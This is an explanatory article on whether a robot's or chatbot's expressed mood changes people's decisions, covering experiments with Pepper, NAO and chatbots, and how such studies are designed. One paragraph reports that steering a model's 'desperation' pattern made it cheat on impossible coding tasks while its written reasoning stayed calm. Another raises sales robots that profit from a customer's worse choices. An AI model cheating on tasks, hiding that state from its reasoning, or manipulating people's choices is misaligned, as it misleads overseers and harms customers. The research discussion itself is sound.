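# Whether an AI System's Expressed Mood Changes Human Decisions, and How to Measure It

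## The question and the terms it needs

Robots, virtual characters and chatbots can sound cheerful, angry, encouraging or scornful, and some can also show a mood with a face or body. Researchers in human–robot interaction, psychology and economics study whether these displays change the decisions of the people who encounter them. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), people sat across a table from Pepper, a humanoid robot, and played a strategy game against it. In each round, the player picked one of eight gates and won or lost points depending on whether a guard stood behind it. Some players heard discouraging comments, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." Others heard "great" in place of "terrible". The question is whether players who hear the discouraging version pick different gates.

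The robot's role as opponent matters because a machine that sells to, bargains with or plays against someone may gain from that person's worse choice. When a machine and a person share a goal, a mood that worsens the person's choices works against that goal, so the machine's builder has a reason to remove it. Roth and colleagues give the example of a sales robot, whose priority may be to complete the sale while the customer wants the product that best meets their needs. If a certain tone made customers choose badly, the seller would profit, and could arrive at that tone without bad intent by keeping whichever version of the robot sold most. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of bargaining between AI agents, points to the rapid adoption of such agents in consumer markets. It is also not obvious which mood a seller would want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a negotiation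 contest in which AI agents with a warm persona left their counterparts more satisfied and reached more agreements, but gained less than dominant agents did. The counterparts were also AI agents, so the result may not apply to people.

The question grew out of research on emotion between people. The influential "Emotions as Social Information" model holds that a display of emotion influences observers through both what they infer from it and what it makes them feel. In the 1990s Rosalind Picard at MIT began the affective computing programme, which, according to the engineers' association IEEE, established that machines could recognise, interpret and simulate emotions. By 2011 de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had people negotiating with virtual agents that expressed anger or happiness, and *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) credits early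 work of this kind with showing that such displays change how much people concede.

Experiments with robot opponents came later. When Roth, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) reported the pilot for the Pepper experiment in *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior*, they knew of no earlier study of how a robot's displays influence a player's strategy, risk-taking or rationality. Their robot spoke prepared lines regardless of how the person was playing. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, compose a new reply each time, and people now play against them too. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* describes a study in which 3,552 participants played classic economic games against either a human or a language model. The study compared types of opponent rather than moods.

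### Display, perception, feeling and decision

Saying that a robot "affects people" doesn't distinguish between what the robot displays, what the person perceives, what the person feels and what the person does. These can vary separately. In the example, the robot displays the word "terrible". The player may or may not perceive the robot as gloomy or hostile, and their own feelings may or may not change. A shift in decisions means a change in what the player does, which here is the gate they pick.

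Recognizing a robot's mood, feeling a change in one's own mood, and deciding differently are separate effects. A player may hear the robot's scorn and feel nothing because it comes from a program. Another may leave in a worse mood but have picked the same gates they would have picked anyway. A third might feel no different but play more cautiously because the robot's remark seemed a fair comment on their last few moves. So when participants call a robot "discouraging" in a questionnaire, they show that they recognized the display, and when they report feeling unhappy, they show that it affected their mood. Neither answer is evidence about their decisions. Much of the early robot work measured only perception. The review in the 2018 pilot lists several humanoid robots whose body movements people could read as emotional, but this does not establish whether anyone then acted differently. The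 Pepper experiment is useful because the researchers controlled the wording, asked players to rate both the robot's mood and their own, and recorded every choice.

None of this requires the machine to feel anything. Pepper's lines came from a simple word-prediction program that filled blanks in ready-made sentences with pleasant or unpleasant words, so any effect they had on the players didn't depend on Pepper having feelings. People wonder more about whether language models have feelings, because their displays of emotion can be very convincing, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an expert consensus that these models lack subjective awareness.

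*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotion concepts, and they changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They add that the findings do not show whether the model feels anything. The study also shows that a model's internal state may not appear in what it writes. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed throughout. In this report, "expressed mood" therefore refers only to what a system displays, not to its internal state.

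### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is a general word for feelings, including emotions and moods. An emotion is a short, fairly intense feeling about a particular event, such as anger at an unfair offer. A mood lasts longer, is more diffuse, and is not about one event. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, cites a 1980 American psychiatric manual that compares emotions to weather and moods to climate. Researchers do not all distinguish the two in the same way. The American Psychological Association's dictionary gives two definitions of mood, one of which is a short-lived emotional state. The distinction is best treated as a convention that keeps studies comparable.

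Two dimensions describe any affective state. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal is how activated it is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. On the unpleasant side, *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* places anger at high arousal and sadness at low. An experiment that compares a "positive" machine with a "negative" one may therefore unintentionally vary arousal as well as valence. Players who heard discouraging lines from the robot Pepper rated it as more aroused as well as less happy, so a difference in their play could come from either.

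Robot researchers have had a practical reason to prefer moods. A robot generally has to interrupt the interaction to show an emotion, as Roth and colleagues explain in the pilot, but it can express a mood through everything it does while the game continues. The remark "you are a terrible player" is about a specific player, so on its own it looks more like an insult than a mood. But the commentary as a whole displays a mood because its tone stays the same for 35 rounds, whether the person is winning or losing.

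### Rationality, risk-taking and strategy

In these experiments, rationality means only choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. An option's expected payoff is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose choosing gate A earns 10 points if it is unguarded and loses 4 if it is guarded, and the chance of a guard is 50%. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. Gate B earns only 6 points and also loses 4 if guarded, but the chance of a guard is 20%, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points. Gate B is therefore the rational choice, although gate A has the bigger prize.

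The rule comes from expected utility theory, where utility is how much a person values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that this can serve as a theory of how people should choose, which may differ from how they do choose. Experimenters usually assume that points in the game measure the player's utility. But a player who happily gives up a point to spite a rude robot gets what they want and still scores as less rational. A drop in measured rationality means that the player chose options worth fewer points on average, not necessarily that they were thinking less clearly.

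Risk-taking is how much uncertainty a person accepts in pursuit of a larger gain, and it is separate from rationality. If the chance of a guard at gate B rises to 30%, gate B's expected payoff falls to 3, the same as gate A's, so neither choice is more rational. Gate A is riskier because it has a higher chance of losing the 4 points, with a bigger prize to make up for it. If scorned players moved from B to A here, they would be taking more risk without being less rational. Most real games mix the two, and separating them takes a well-chosen set of options.

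A decision involves strategy towards an opponent when the best move may depend on what the other side will do. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player receives a reward R if both cooperate and a punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the "sucker" payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, for example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate (3 points each) than if they both defect (1 point each).

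If the opponent cooperates with probability q, then under the payoffs above defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) on average and cooperating earns 3q. Defecting is ahead by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q. So if the game lasts one round and the player cares only about points, a smile that convinces the player that the machine will cooperate gives no reason to cooperate back, and it slightly increases the advantage of defecting.

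In repeated rounds, unlike a single round, players can reward or punish earlier moves, so it helps to know what kind of opponent they face. People seem to reason this way about machines. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants who believed they faced a rule-based program said they would betray it early to find out how it punished. They were more careful with a supposed language model, which they credited with greater emotional capacity. A mood that leads people to cooperate more can leave both sides richer while lowering the players' score for one-round rationality, so "better decisions" is too vague an outcome for an experiment to measure.

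### Random assignment, study designs and effect size

Suppose players could choose which robot to face, and the confident ones chose the scornful robot. If they played well because they were confident, scorn could look harmless or even helpful. Each player has two possible results, one with each robot, but the researcher sees only one of them. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, List (2025) calls this a missing-data problem. Comparing players who chose their own robot introduces selection bias, meaning differences between the groups that would have existed whatever the robot did. Random assignment, for example by coin flip, removes that bias because confidence can no longer influence which robot a player faces. The groups in any one experiment can still differ by chance, especially if they are small.

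In a between-subjects design, each participant interacts with only one version of the AI system. In a within-subjects design, each participant interacts with every version in turn, and the researcher compares each person's responses across versions. List shows how the second design can help, using the prices that six sports card dealers offered to male and female buyers. When only each dealer's first offer was counted, three to women and three to men, prices were $1.67 higher for women on average. When both offers from every dealer were counted, the gap was $10. The first comparison hid most of the difference because the dealers who happened to meet a man first charged more in general.

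The main drawback of the within-subjects design is carryover, where one condition changes behaviour in the next. List recounts an experiment by Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer $250. Of those who saw only that case, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who also judged a $1,000 lie. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which the KPU textbook chapter *Experimental Design* describes as testing different participants in different orders. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly over the conditions and lets the researcher check whether order mattered. Moods are harder to counterbalance because they last. Someone a robot has belittled for 35 rounds may still be affected when they meet the encouraging version ten minutes later. For this question, a between-subjects comparison is usually safer, even though it needs more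 people.

An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mood had no effect, and it depends heavily on the number of participants, as *Generalized Cohen's d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings* points out. One common effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among individuals. If encouraged players average 105 points, discouraged players average 100, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.25. That difference could not be distinguished from chance with twenty players in each group but would be clear with two thousand in each, even though d is the same. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends reporting effect sizes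 partly because later researchers can use them to decide how many participants they need. Studies that vary several factors at once often report partial eta squared instead, which is the share of the variance that one factor explains after excluding the variance explained by the others.

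## How a displayed mood could reach a decision

Suppose players who face a discouraging Pepper robot pick worse gates than players who face an encouraging one. The robot's commentary made a difference, but it could have done so through four causal routes. Some players may have caught the gloom the robot displayed and become pessimistic about every gate (contagion). Others may have taken the scorn as a sign that the robot knew how to beat them (inference). The talk may have distracted players from comparing payoffs (attention). Losing players may also have learned from "you are a terrible player" that their approach wasn't working, in which case a printed note would have had the same effect (content).

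The routes predict different results, so an experimenter should decide which one to test before designing the experiment. If players catch the robot's mood, their own mood should change, and the effect should last for a while in a second game without the robot. If they read the display as information about the opponent, the effect should disappear once they learn that a program picks the remarks at random. If the robot distracts players, it may slow them down whether it is cheerful or scornful. If only the content of the remarks matters, the same sentences should have the same effect as plain text on a screen. An experiment that records only gate choices can't distinguish between these routes.

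### Reading a mood as information

Van Kleef (2009), in *How Emotions Regulate Social Life*, introduced the "Emotions as Social Information" model and pointed out that its two routes, inference and feeling, may lead to different behaviour. If a seller reacts angrily to a low offer, for example, a buyer who infers that the offer is below the seller's limit will raise it, but one who takes offence may refuse to raise it or walk away.

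The model assumes, as Van Kleef states in *Exploring the Social Nature of Emotion*, that social life is ambiguous, so people look to others' emotions to understand what is going on. Van Kleef and colleagues add that observers' feelings best explain the effects of emotional displays when people are cooperating, while observers' inferences matter more when people are competing. If that also holds for machines, a machine opponent's displayed mood would most likely affect decisions through inference. Most of the evidence that people catch moods from machines comes from settings where the machine was not an opponent, so it may not apply to opponents.

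Reverse appraisal is one account of how people draw inferences from a displayed emotion. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise when someone judges an event to be good or bad for their goals, so an observer can reason backwards from the emotion to the goals. An opponent that smiles after both sides cooperate probably wanted cooperation, whereas one that smiles after exploiting the player probably wanted to exploit them. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in five experiments. In the first, people responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive counterpart than to a smile from a cooperative one. Contagion alone can't explain this, because it would make a smile pleasant in both cases.

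Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an observer can learn from a display. Suppose a buyer thinks the lowest price a seller would accept is equally likely to be $40 or $60. Sellers with a $60 minimum react angrily to a $45 offer 80% of the time, and sellers with a $40 minimum do so 40% of the time. If the seller reacts angrily, the probability that the minimum is $60 rises from 1/2 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, and the expected minimum rises from $50 to about $53. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* applies similar reasoning to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people use a partner's moves and expressions together to judge how much the partner cares about the other side's payoff.

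The buyer learns something from anger only because one kind of seller is more likely to show it than the other. A machine that sounds angry at every offer, whatever its limit, gives the buyer no information. This is a particular problem for a constant mood like Pepper's. A player who understood that the tone never varied could infer nothing from it about how the game was going, and a player who didn't understand this could draw a wrong inference.

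### Catching the mood

For contagion to affect a decision, the display has to change the observer's feelings, and those feelings have to change the decision. The first step may happen through mimicry, in which people unconsciously copy an expression and begin to feel the mood that goes with it, or through learned associations between other people's expressions and their own feelings. Experiments with machines provide some evidence for the first step and much less for the second.

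In 2014, researchers at Delft University of Technology reported an experiment with NAO, a humanoid robot without facial expressions. NAO made sequences of arm gestures, and 36 students tried to repeat them in the right order. The robot displayed its mood through its movements, for example with faster, larger gestures for a positive mood and slower, smaller ones for a negative mood. Its voice stayed neutral. Each student played one session with each mood, in counterbalanced order. Half the students had easy sequences and half had difficult ones.

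Students noticed the difference in the robot's mood at both levels of difficulty, although they rated the "negative" robot as passive rather than unpleasant. In the easy game, their own mood followed the robot's in both valence and arousal, but they scored about the same with either robot. In the difficult game, their mood did not change significantly, but they scored higher with the negative robot. The researchers had predicted higher scores with the negative robot because earlier psychological work links neutral-to-negative moods with attention to detail.

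The robot changed reported mood in one group and performance in the other, which weakens the claim that mood caused the change in performance. The researchers suggested that concentrating on difficult sequences may have interfered with contagion, that the difficulty had already lowered everyone's mood, or that the easy game was too easy for scores to improve. But students got only 72% of the easy sequences right on average, so there was some room to improve. The robot's speed, rather than mood, may also explain the change in performance, because the negative robot moved more slowly and slow gestures may be easier to remember. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a robot's movements can change how people feel during an undemanding task, but weak evidence that the feeling changes what they do.

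Tsai and colleagues had already found that smiling virtual characters made people happier, but that the effect weakened when people had to make decisions in a strategic game. Mood contagion may therefore be weaker when a decision is hard than when it is easy. The Delft students also drew inferences from a mood that carried no information. One attributed the robot's negative mood to mistakes in the game, although the program had fixed the mood for the whole session.

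De Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator*, tested contagion in groups. A NAO robot led 110 students, in 29 small groups, through five tasks about student health. It used the same words with every group, but the researchers varied its voice, eye lights, posture and gestures to make its manner positive, neutral or negative. After each task, students used five-point scales to rate the robot's mood, their own mood and how well the group was working.

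Students' mood differed only slightly between the robots, although the paper's subtitle states that robot expressions cause mood contagion. On average, students rated the pleasantness of their own mood at 3.92 with the positive robot and 3.79 with both the neutral and the negative one. The researchers found no significant direct effect of the robot's manner on students' mood, but they did find an indirect effect through students' ratings of the robot's pleasantness. Compared with the negative manner, the positive manner raised those ratings by 0.67 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.49-point increase in students' ratings of their own mood. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.32 points. The estimated direct effect was −0.21 points, so the total effect was only about 0.11 points.

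The second link in this chain is also open to doubt. The researchers randomly assigned the robot's manner, but they could not assign how pleasant each student found it. Students who were already enjoying themselves may have judged the robot more kindly, which would produce the same correlation without any contagion. A similar doubt applies to the reported benefits for the group. Students in a better mood rated cooperation more highly, but the average rating was highest with the negative robot, at 4.53, compared with 4.43 for the positive one. Students reported all of these outcomes themselves, so the experiment does not show whether any group worked differently.

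A conversation gives a machine more ways to affect someone's feelings than a posture does. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes a 2025 working paper by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih. More than 1,200 people described an incident at work that had made them angry, rated their anger from 1 to 7, and then discussed the incident with a chatbot. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. The average drop in anger was:

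| What participants believed they were talking to | Chatbot acknowledged their feelings | Chatbot did not |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chatbot | 1.18 points | 0.92 points |
| A human expert | 1.49 points | 1.24 points |

Empathy added about a quarter of a point in each case, and believing the expert was human added about 0.3, but most of the drop occurred without either.

The study shows that a chatbot's expressed concern can make people less angry. This isn't contagion, which would have made them concerned too. Participants also rated the empathetic chatbot as more expert, so they may have responded partly to what they inferred about its competence. A lower anger rating doesn't show whether someone would then handle the dispute at work any differently.

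A displayed mood may change how people feel without changing what they decide. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma reported in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions*, the opponent's expressions strongly affected players' feelings, while its earlier moves strongly affected their decisions. An experiment on contagion therefore has to measure both feelings and decisions, and show that the change in feelings led to the change in decisions.

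### Good moods and risk

Even if a player catches a good mood, it isn't obvious whether they will take more risks or fewer. Forgas's affect infusion model (1995) holds that mood influences a judgement when people have to work it out rather than recall an answer they already have. It predicts that people in a good mood will take more risks, because they notice more of the favourable information and expect better results. Mood maintenance theory, which Isen and Patrick proposed in 1983, predicts that they will take fewer, because they avoid gambles that might spoil their mood.

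Gate A in the earlier example offered even chances of winning 10 points or losing 4, so a player who cares only about expected payoff would be indifferent between it and a certain 3 points. Under affect infusion, a good mood might raise the player's estimate of the chance of winning to 60%. The gate seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 points, so the player gambles. Under mood maintenance, the estimate can stay at 50%, but a loss also spoils the player's mood. If the player values that mood at 2 points, the gate is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points, so the player takes the certain 3.

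One way to separate the theories is to ask players how likely they think they are to win. Affect infusion should raise their estimates, while mood maintenance can make players more cautious without changing their estimates. The two theories may also apply in different games, because optimism can affect players' estimates more when they have to guess the odds than when the game states them exactly.

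In *The Cautious Smile*, Ng, Lim and colleagues used emojis to test the two theories against each other. They asked 399 people to make 30 choices between a lottery and a certain payment, with either a smiling or a neutral emoji on every page. People who saw the smiling emoji chose the certain payment about 0.6 more times per ten choices than those who saw the neutral one. This difference was not significant at the 5% level. It rose to 0.9 and became significant after the researchers excluded 162 participants who had switched back and forth between the options.

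The direction of the result fits mood maintenance, but the theory requires a good mood to protect, and people who saw the smile did not report a significantly better mood. Nor did they report feeling significantly more relaxed or more likely to win. Ng and colleagues suggest that people may protect their mood without being aware of it. That is possible, but the smile could also have influenced choices without affecting mood, for instance by making people suspicious of the lottery. A shift towards safe choices therefore can't confirm a theory about mood on its own.

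### Attention and content

A hostile machine could also change decisions by making people more alert. Spatola and colleagues (2018) studied this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word. Naming the colour takes longer when the word names a different one, such as "blue" in green letters. The extra time, called Stroop interference, measures how well people control their attention.

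The experiment had 58 participants, according to Futurism. They first did the task alone, then some repeated it alone while others repeated it with a small humanoid robot, Meccanoid, watching them. Before this second session, Meccanoid had a short conversation with each participant, acting either pleasant or unpleasant. For example, according to MacSurfer, when participants asked what it would want a new friend to know, the unpleasant version replied that it was bored and the pleasant one that it already liked the friend a lot. Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues (2025), reviewing the results in *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?*, report that interference was lower with the unpleasant robot than with the pleasant one or with no robot. Spatola's explanation is that people found the unpleasant robot threatening and unpredictable, so they watched it more closely and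 became more alert.

Later experiments give this explanation mixed support. In one, with 118 participants and the same model of robot, interference fell after people had talked with the robot, while a robot that had never spoken to them made no difference. In a separate pretest, the conversation had made people see the robot as warmer and less mechanical, so a threat does not seem to be necessary. Koelsch (2021), in *Impact of social presence of humanoid robots*, reports that people responded more slowly beside a robot that the researchers had presented as good at the task, while one presented as incompetent had no effect. Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance*, also report worse performance on an attention task. By contrast, *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* reports that people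 were better at stopping an action when they thought a robot was monitoring them. None of these experiments repeated Spatola's comparison between a pleasant robot and an unpleasant one, so none directly replicates his group's central result.

Some of the effect may come simply from having company. In *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance*, Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2024) combined 33 studies with 1,766 participants. Stroop interference was lower when other people were present, with an effect size of 0.30 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. The effect was stronger when those people were paying attention to the participant, but it disappeared when their stated purpose was to evaluate. An experiment that compares a scornful robot with an empty room therefore also needs a neutral robot, to separate the effect of scorn from the effect of company.

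Greater alertness doesn't guarantee better decisions, because an alert player might spend the extra attention on the robot instead of comparing the gates more carefully. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) reports in *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* that people playing a competitive game against the humanoid robot iCub took longer to decide when it looked at them. Some of Pepper's opponents also reported being distracted. An effect like this can show up in response times even when the final choices stay the same.

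In the content route, unlike the others, the mood plays no role. "You keep choosing the same gate" is useful to a player in any tone of voice. If a discouraging robot makes remarks like this and an encouraging robot offers only praise, the two differ in information as well as mood. Changing even one word can change the information. Someone who believes the robot has a reason to change strategy after hearing "terrible player" and to keep it after hearing "great player". De Rooij and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the robot's words the same and changing only its delivery. Li and Shih could not avoid it so easily, because a chatbot has to say something different to acknowledge a person's anger.

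### When two effects cancel out

A displayed mood can affect a decision through more than one route at once, and the routes can have opposite effects. *Opening the Black Box of Emotion Expression* (Xiao, Li and Gonzalez Jimenez, 2026) studied how a counterpart's anger affects negotiation in an online experiment with 800 participants. It measured participants' offers, their altruism, and their beliefs about the counterpart's reservation price.

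Anger reduced altruism, which tends to lower offers, but it also led people to expect a higher reservation price, which tends to raise them. Xiao and colleagues describe the first effect as emotional and the second as an inference. The two offset each other, so anger did not change offers on average. If the researchers had measured only offers, they might have concluded that people ignored the anger.

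In an example with invented numbers, people offer a calm counterpart $50 on average. If the counterpart displays anger instead, they expect its reservation price to be $5 higher and raise their offer by 80 cents for each of those dollars, which adds $4. The anger also lowers their altruism by 2 points on a ten-point scale, and each lost point reduces the offer by $2, which subtracts $4. The two effects cancel, so the average offer stays at $50 even though people's reasons for making it have changed.

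Xiao and colleagues also found that anger made the reservation price seem less ambiguous, especially when the counterpart was male. They measured ambiguity by how poorly people distinguished between more and less likely possibilities. Anger therefore seems to have affected both where people thought the counterpart's limit was and how clearly they thought they could judge it.

An average effect of zero can thus result from two opposing effects, which may not cancel in another setting. If people feel little altruism towards a machine, its anger can't reduce that altruism by much. What they infer from the anger about its reservation price could then have the larger effect, and their offers would rise. If people already know the machine's reservation price, they learn nothing about it from the anger, and the loss of altruism could lower their offers. The experiment studied negotiation between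 people, so these claims about machines are predictions.

A null result does not always mean that opposing effects cancelled out. Xiao and colleagues could identify the two effects because they measured altruism and beliefs separately from offers. An experiment on an AI system's displayed mood likewise needs to measure the decision and, separately, each route it is designed to distinguish.

| Route | What it predicts | Measurement that separates it |
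|---|---|---|
| Contagion | The player's mood moves towards the machine's, and later choices shift too. A good mood increases risk-taking under affect infusion and reduces it under mood maintenance. | The player's own mood before and after the display, estimates of the chance of winning, and choices in a second task without the machine |
| Inference | The player's beliefs about the machine's aims or limits change. The effect shrinks if the player learns that the display is unrelated to them. | The player's estimate of the machine's next move or reservation price, with a comparison group that knows the display is random |
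| Attention | Response times and errors change, and a cheerful display may distract as much as a scornful one. | Response times, errors and memory for the payoffs, compared with a neutral machine and with no machine |
| Content | The same words have the same effect without the mood. | Choices after reading the same words as plain text, without an expressive voice, face or movement |

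## Giving the machine a mood while keeping everything else the same

An experiment on expressed mood needs at least two versions of a machine that differ in mood and, as far as possible, in nothing else. If the cheerful version also talks more, plays better or gives different advice, researchers can't tell which of these differences changed people's choices, even with random assignment. Mood can rarely be isolated perfectly, because a machine can show it only by doing something, such as choosing a word or moving an arm, that may also affect people in other ways.

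### Choosing the display

Words are the easiest way to display a mood. They work in any chatbot, and a researcher can check every sentence before the experiment starts. But a cheerful sentence and a gloomy one usually mean different things. Voice, face and body avoid this problem because a machine can deliver the same sentence in two ways, though they have their own side effects. The NAO robot at Delft moved slowly when it displayed a gloomy mood, which may have made its gestures easier to remember, and the iCub robot delayed people's decisions just by looking at them.

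Displays other than words have affected people. In the research that Roth and colleagues reviewed for their pilot, an expressive face on a screen encouraged people to interact with a robot called Vikia, and people remembered more when a virtual character called Greta expressed emotion consistently. These effects were on engagement and memory rather than on choices between options. The team varied only Pepper's words.

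A machine's mood can stay constant or react to events. Pepper's stayed constant, so everyone in a group got the same treatment whatever they did. If the mood reacts to events, players partly determine their own treatment. For example, if a virtual opponent smiles whenever the player cooperates, someone who cooperates in 18 of 20 rounds sees 18 smiles and someone who cooperates in 5 sees 5, so smiles and cooperation are correlated even if the smiles have no effect. The researcher can still compare everyone who met the smiling opponent with everyone who met an expressionless one, but can't treat the number of smiles as a cause. Reactions are still better for studying how players infer an opponent's aims, because a smile reveals those aims only if it depends on what just happened. With a constant mood, players may think a robot is broken rather than gloomy if it keeps telling them they are doing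 badly while they are winning.

With a fixed script, every participant hears the same lines, but the machine can't respond to participants. A live language model can respond, but each participant then has a different conversation. As a compromise, researchers can generate a few hundred lines with a language model in advance, check them all, and use a simple program to choose among them during the game.

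### Opposite moods or a neutral condition

Comparing a mood with its opposite gives the largest contrast, so it needs the fewest participants. But it can't show which mood made the difference. Suppose players encouraged by a robot average 105 points and players discouraged by it average 95. If players with a neutral robot would also have averaged 105, discouragement lowered scores and encouragement had no effect. If they would have averaged 95, encouragement raised scores and discouragement had no effect. If they would have averaged 110, both lowered scores.

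The Pepper experiment compared only encouraging and discouraging commentary. In the pilot, the team planned to use practice rounds against a computer as a baseline. Those rounds always came first and involved no robot, so practice or the robot's presence could also explain any later change. A better baseline would have the same robot make the same number of neutral remarks.

Neutral remarks are hard to write because people may find a plain sentence cold when they expect a friendly one. Researchers should therefore ask people to rate the neutral version too, instead of assuming that it falls halfway between the others.

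### How the Carnegie Mellon team matched its sentences

For the Pepper experiment, a team at Carnegie Mellon University wanted encouraging and discouraging remarks that were otherwise alike. They started with neutral sentences, each with a blank, such as "Honestly this game is a ___ experience." A program then scored candidate words on how well they fitted the surrounding words and how pleasant or unpleasant they were.

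The program measured fit with two-word and three-word sequence models, which estimate a word's probability from one and two neighbouring words respectively. The team ran both models forwards, from the words before the blank, and backwards, from the words after it, which gave four estimates. For the pilot, the team trained the models on mixed texts, including presidential speeches and the Book of Genesis. For the main experiment, they used film scripts, which are closer to how people talk.

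The team estimated each probability by counting words in the scripts. Suppose "are a" appears 50 times, "great" comes next in 4 of those cases, and 30 different words could fill the slot. The simple estimate for "great" would be 4/50. The team added 1 to the count for every word so that words that never appeared in that position wouldn't get a probability of zero. The estimate for "great" then becomes (4 + 1) / (50 + 30), or about 0.06.

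For pleasantness, the program used AFINN, a list that rates English words from −5 (very unpleasant) to +5 (very pleasant). Roth and colleagues combined everything into one score for each candidate word w:

Score(w) = z₁P(w | next two words) + z₂P(w | next word) + z₃P(w | previous two words) + z₄P(w | previous word) + z₅ × A × V(w)

P is a probability from one of the sequence models, and V(w) is the word's AFINN rating, or 0 if the word is not on the list. A is +1 for an encouraging sentence and −1 for a discouraging one, so unpleasant words score higher when the robot is meant to discourage someone. The weights z₁ to z₅ set how much each part counts and add up to at most 1.

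In the pilot, all five weights were 0.2, and the team divided the AFINN ratings by 5 to keep them between 0 and 1 in size. This favours extreme words. In an invented example, "good" and "superb" are candidates for an encouraging sentence. "Good" has four probabilities that add up to 0.30 and a rating of 3, so it scores 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18. "Superb" is much rarer, with probabilities that add up to 0.02, but its rating is 5, so it scores higher, at 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.204. The formula could easily select a strong word that didn't suit the sentence, so the researchers removed ungrammatical, illogical or inappropriate words by hand. When several words tied, they chose the one they preferred. The pairs therefore depended partly on the judgment of people who knew what the experiment was about.

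Two of the resulting pairs were:

| Stem | Encouraging word | Discouraging word |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly this game is a ___ experience. | wonderful | bad |
| Over the course of the game your playing has become ___. | brilliant | confused |

A real strength of changing a single word is that length, grammar and timing stay almost identical. The first pair also keeps the advice the same, because neither version refers to the player's choices. The advice differs in the second pair because "brilliant" and "confused", like "great player" and "terrible player", give anyone who believes the robot a reason to keep or change their strategy.

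"Brilliant" praises the quality of the play, while "confused" describes the player's state of mind, so the two words aren't opposites. The formula allows such pairs because it scores each word separately and has no term that keeps the two words close in meaning. The same thing happened with "practiced" and "bizarre", which the robot used to describe how players considered their moves. So when the discouraged players chose less rationally, the cause could have been the gloom, the criticism or both.

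A stricter version would use only stems about something other than the player's decisions, such as the room or the robot's own day. The formula could also supply a neutral version if A is set to 0, which removes the pleasantness term so that the program picks whichever word fits best. Someone would still have to check that the results are neutral, since the most likely word in many sentences is mildly positive, such as "good".

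### What a language model changes

Language models solve some of these problems. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are better suited than people to play negotiators in experiments. People vary in how they interpret an instruction such as "be somewhat warm", and they drift from it when the other side is hostile. An AI agent can hold an assigned level of warmth or dominance more consistently, start each negotiation unaffected by the last one, and combine high warmth with high dominance, which few people can sustain. Researchers can also run thousands of agents at once.

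Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that the levels may not be evenly spaced, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 out of 100 may change an agent's behaviour less than raising it from 70 to 80. Results may also depend on the model. Their method is hard to apply to research on mood because it varies an agent's whole persona, including how hard it bargains. An experiment on expressed mood needs to change the agent's tone while keeping its bargaining the same.

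Language models given a mood don't automatically keep the rest of their behavior the same. In *Deal Me Maybe*, five language models bargained over real products, with a prompt that assigned each buyer and seller an emotion or none. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was too low for any valid deal. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy ones. Angry buyers also stopped sooner, after about 6 turns instead of 11.

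Naming anger in the prompt was enough to change how the models bargained. The original anger prompt also told the agent to respond firmly and resist discount requests, which could explain part of the result. But a second version that named the emotion without any such instruction produced average deal rates of about 0.4%, 15% and 29%, almost exactly as before.

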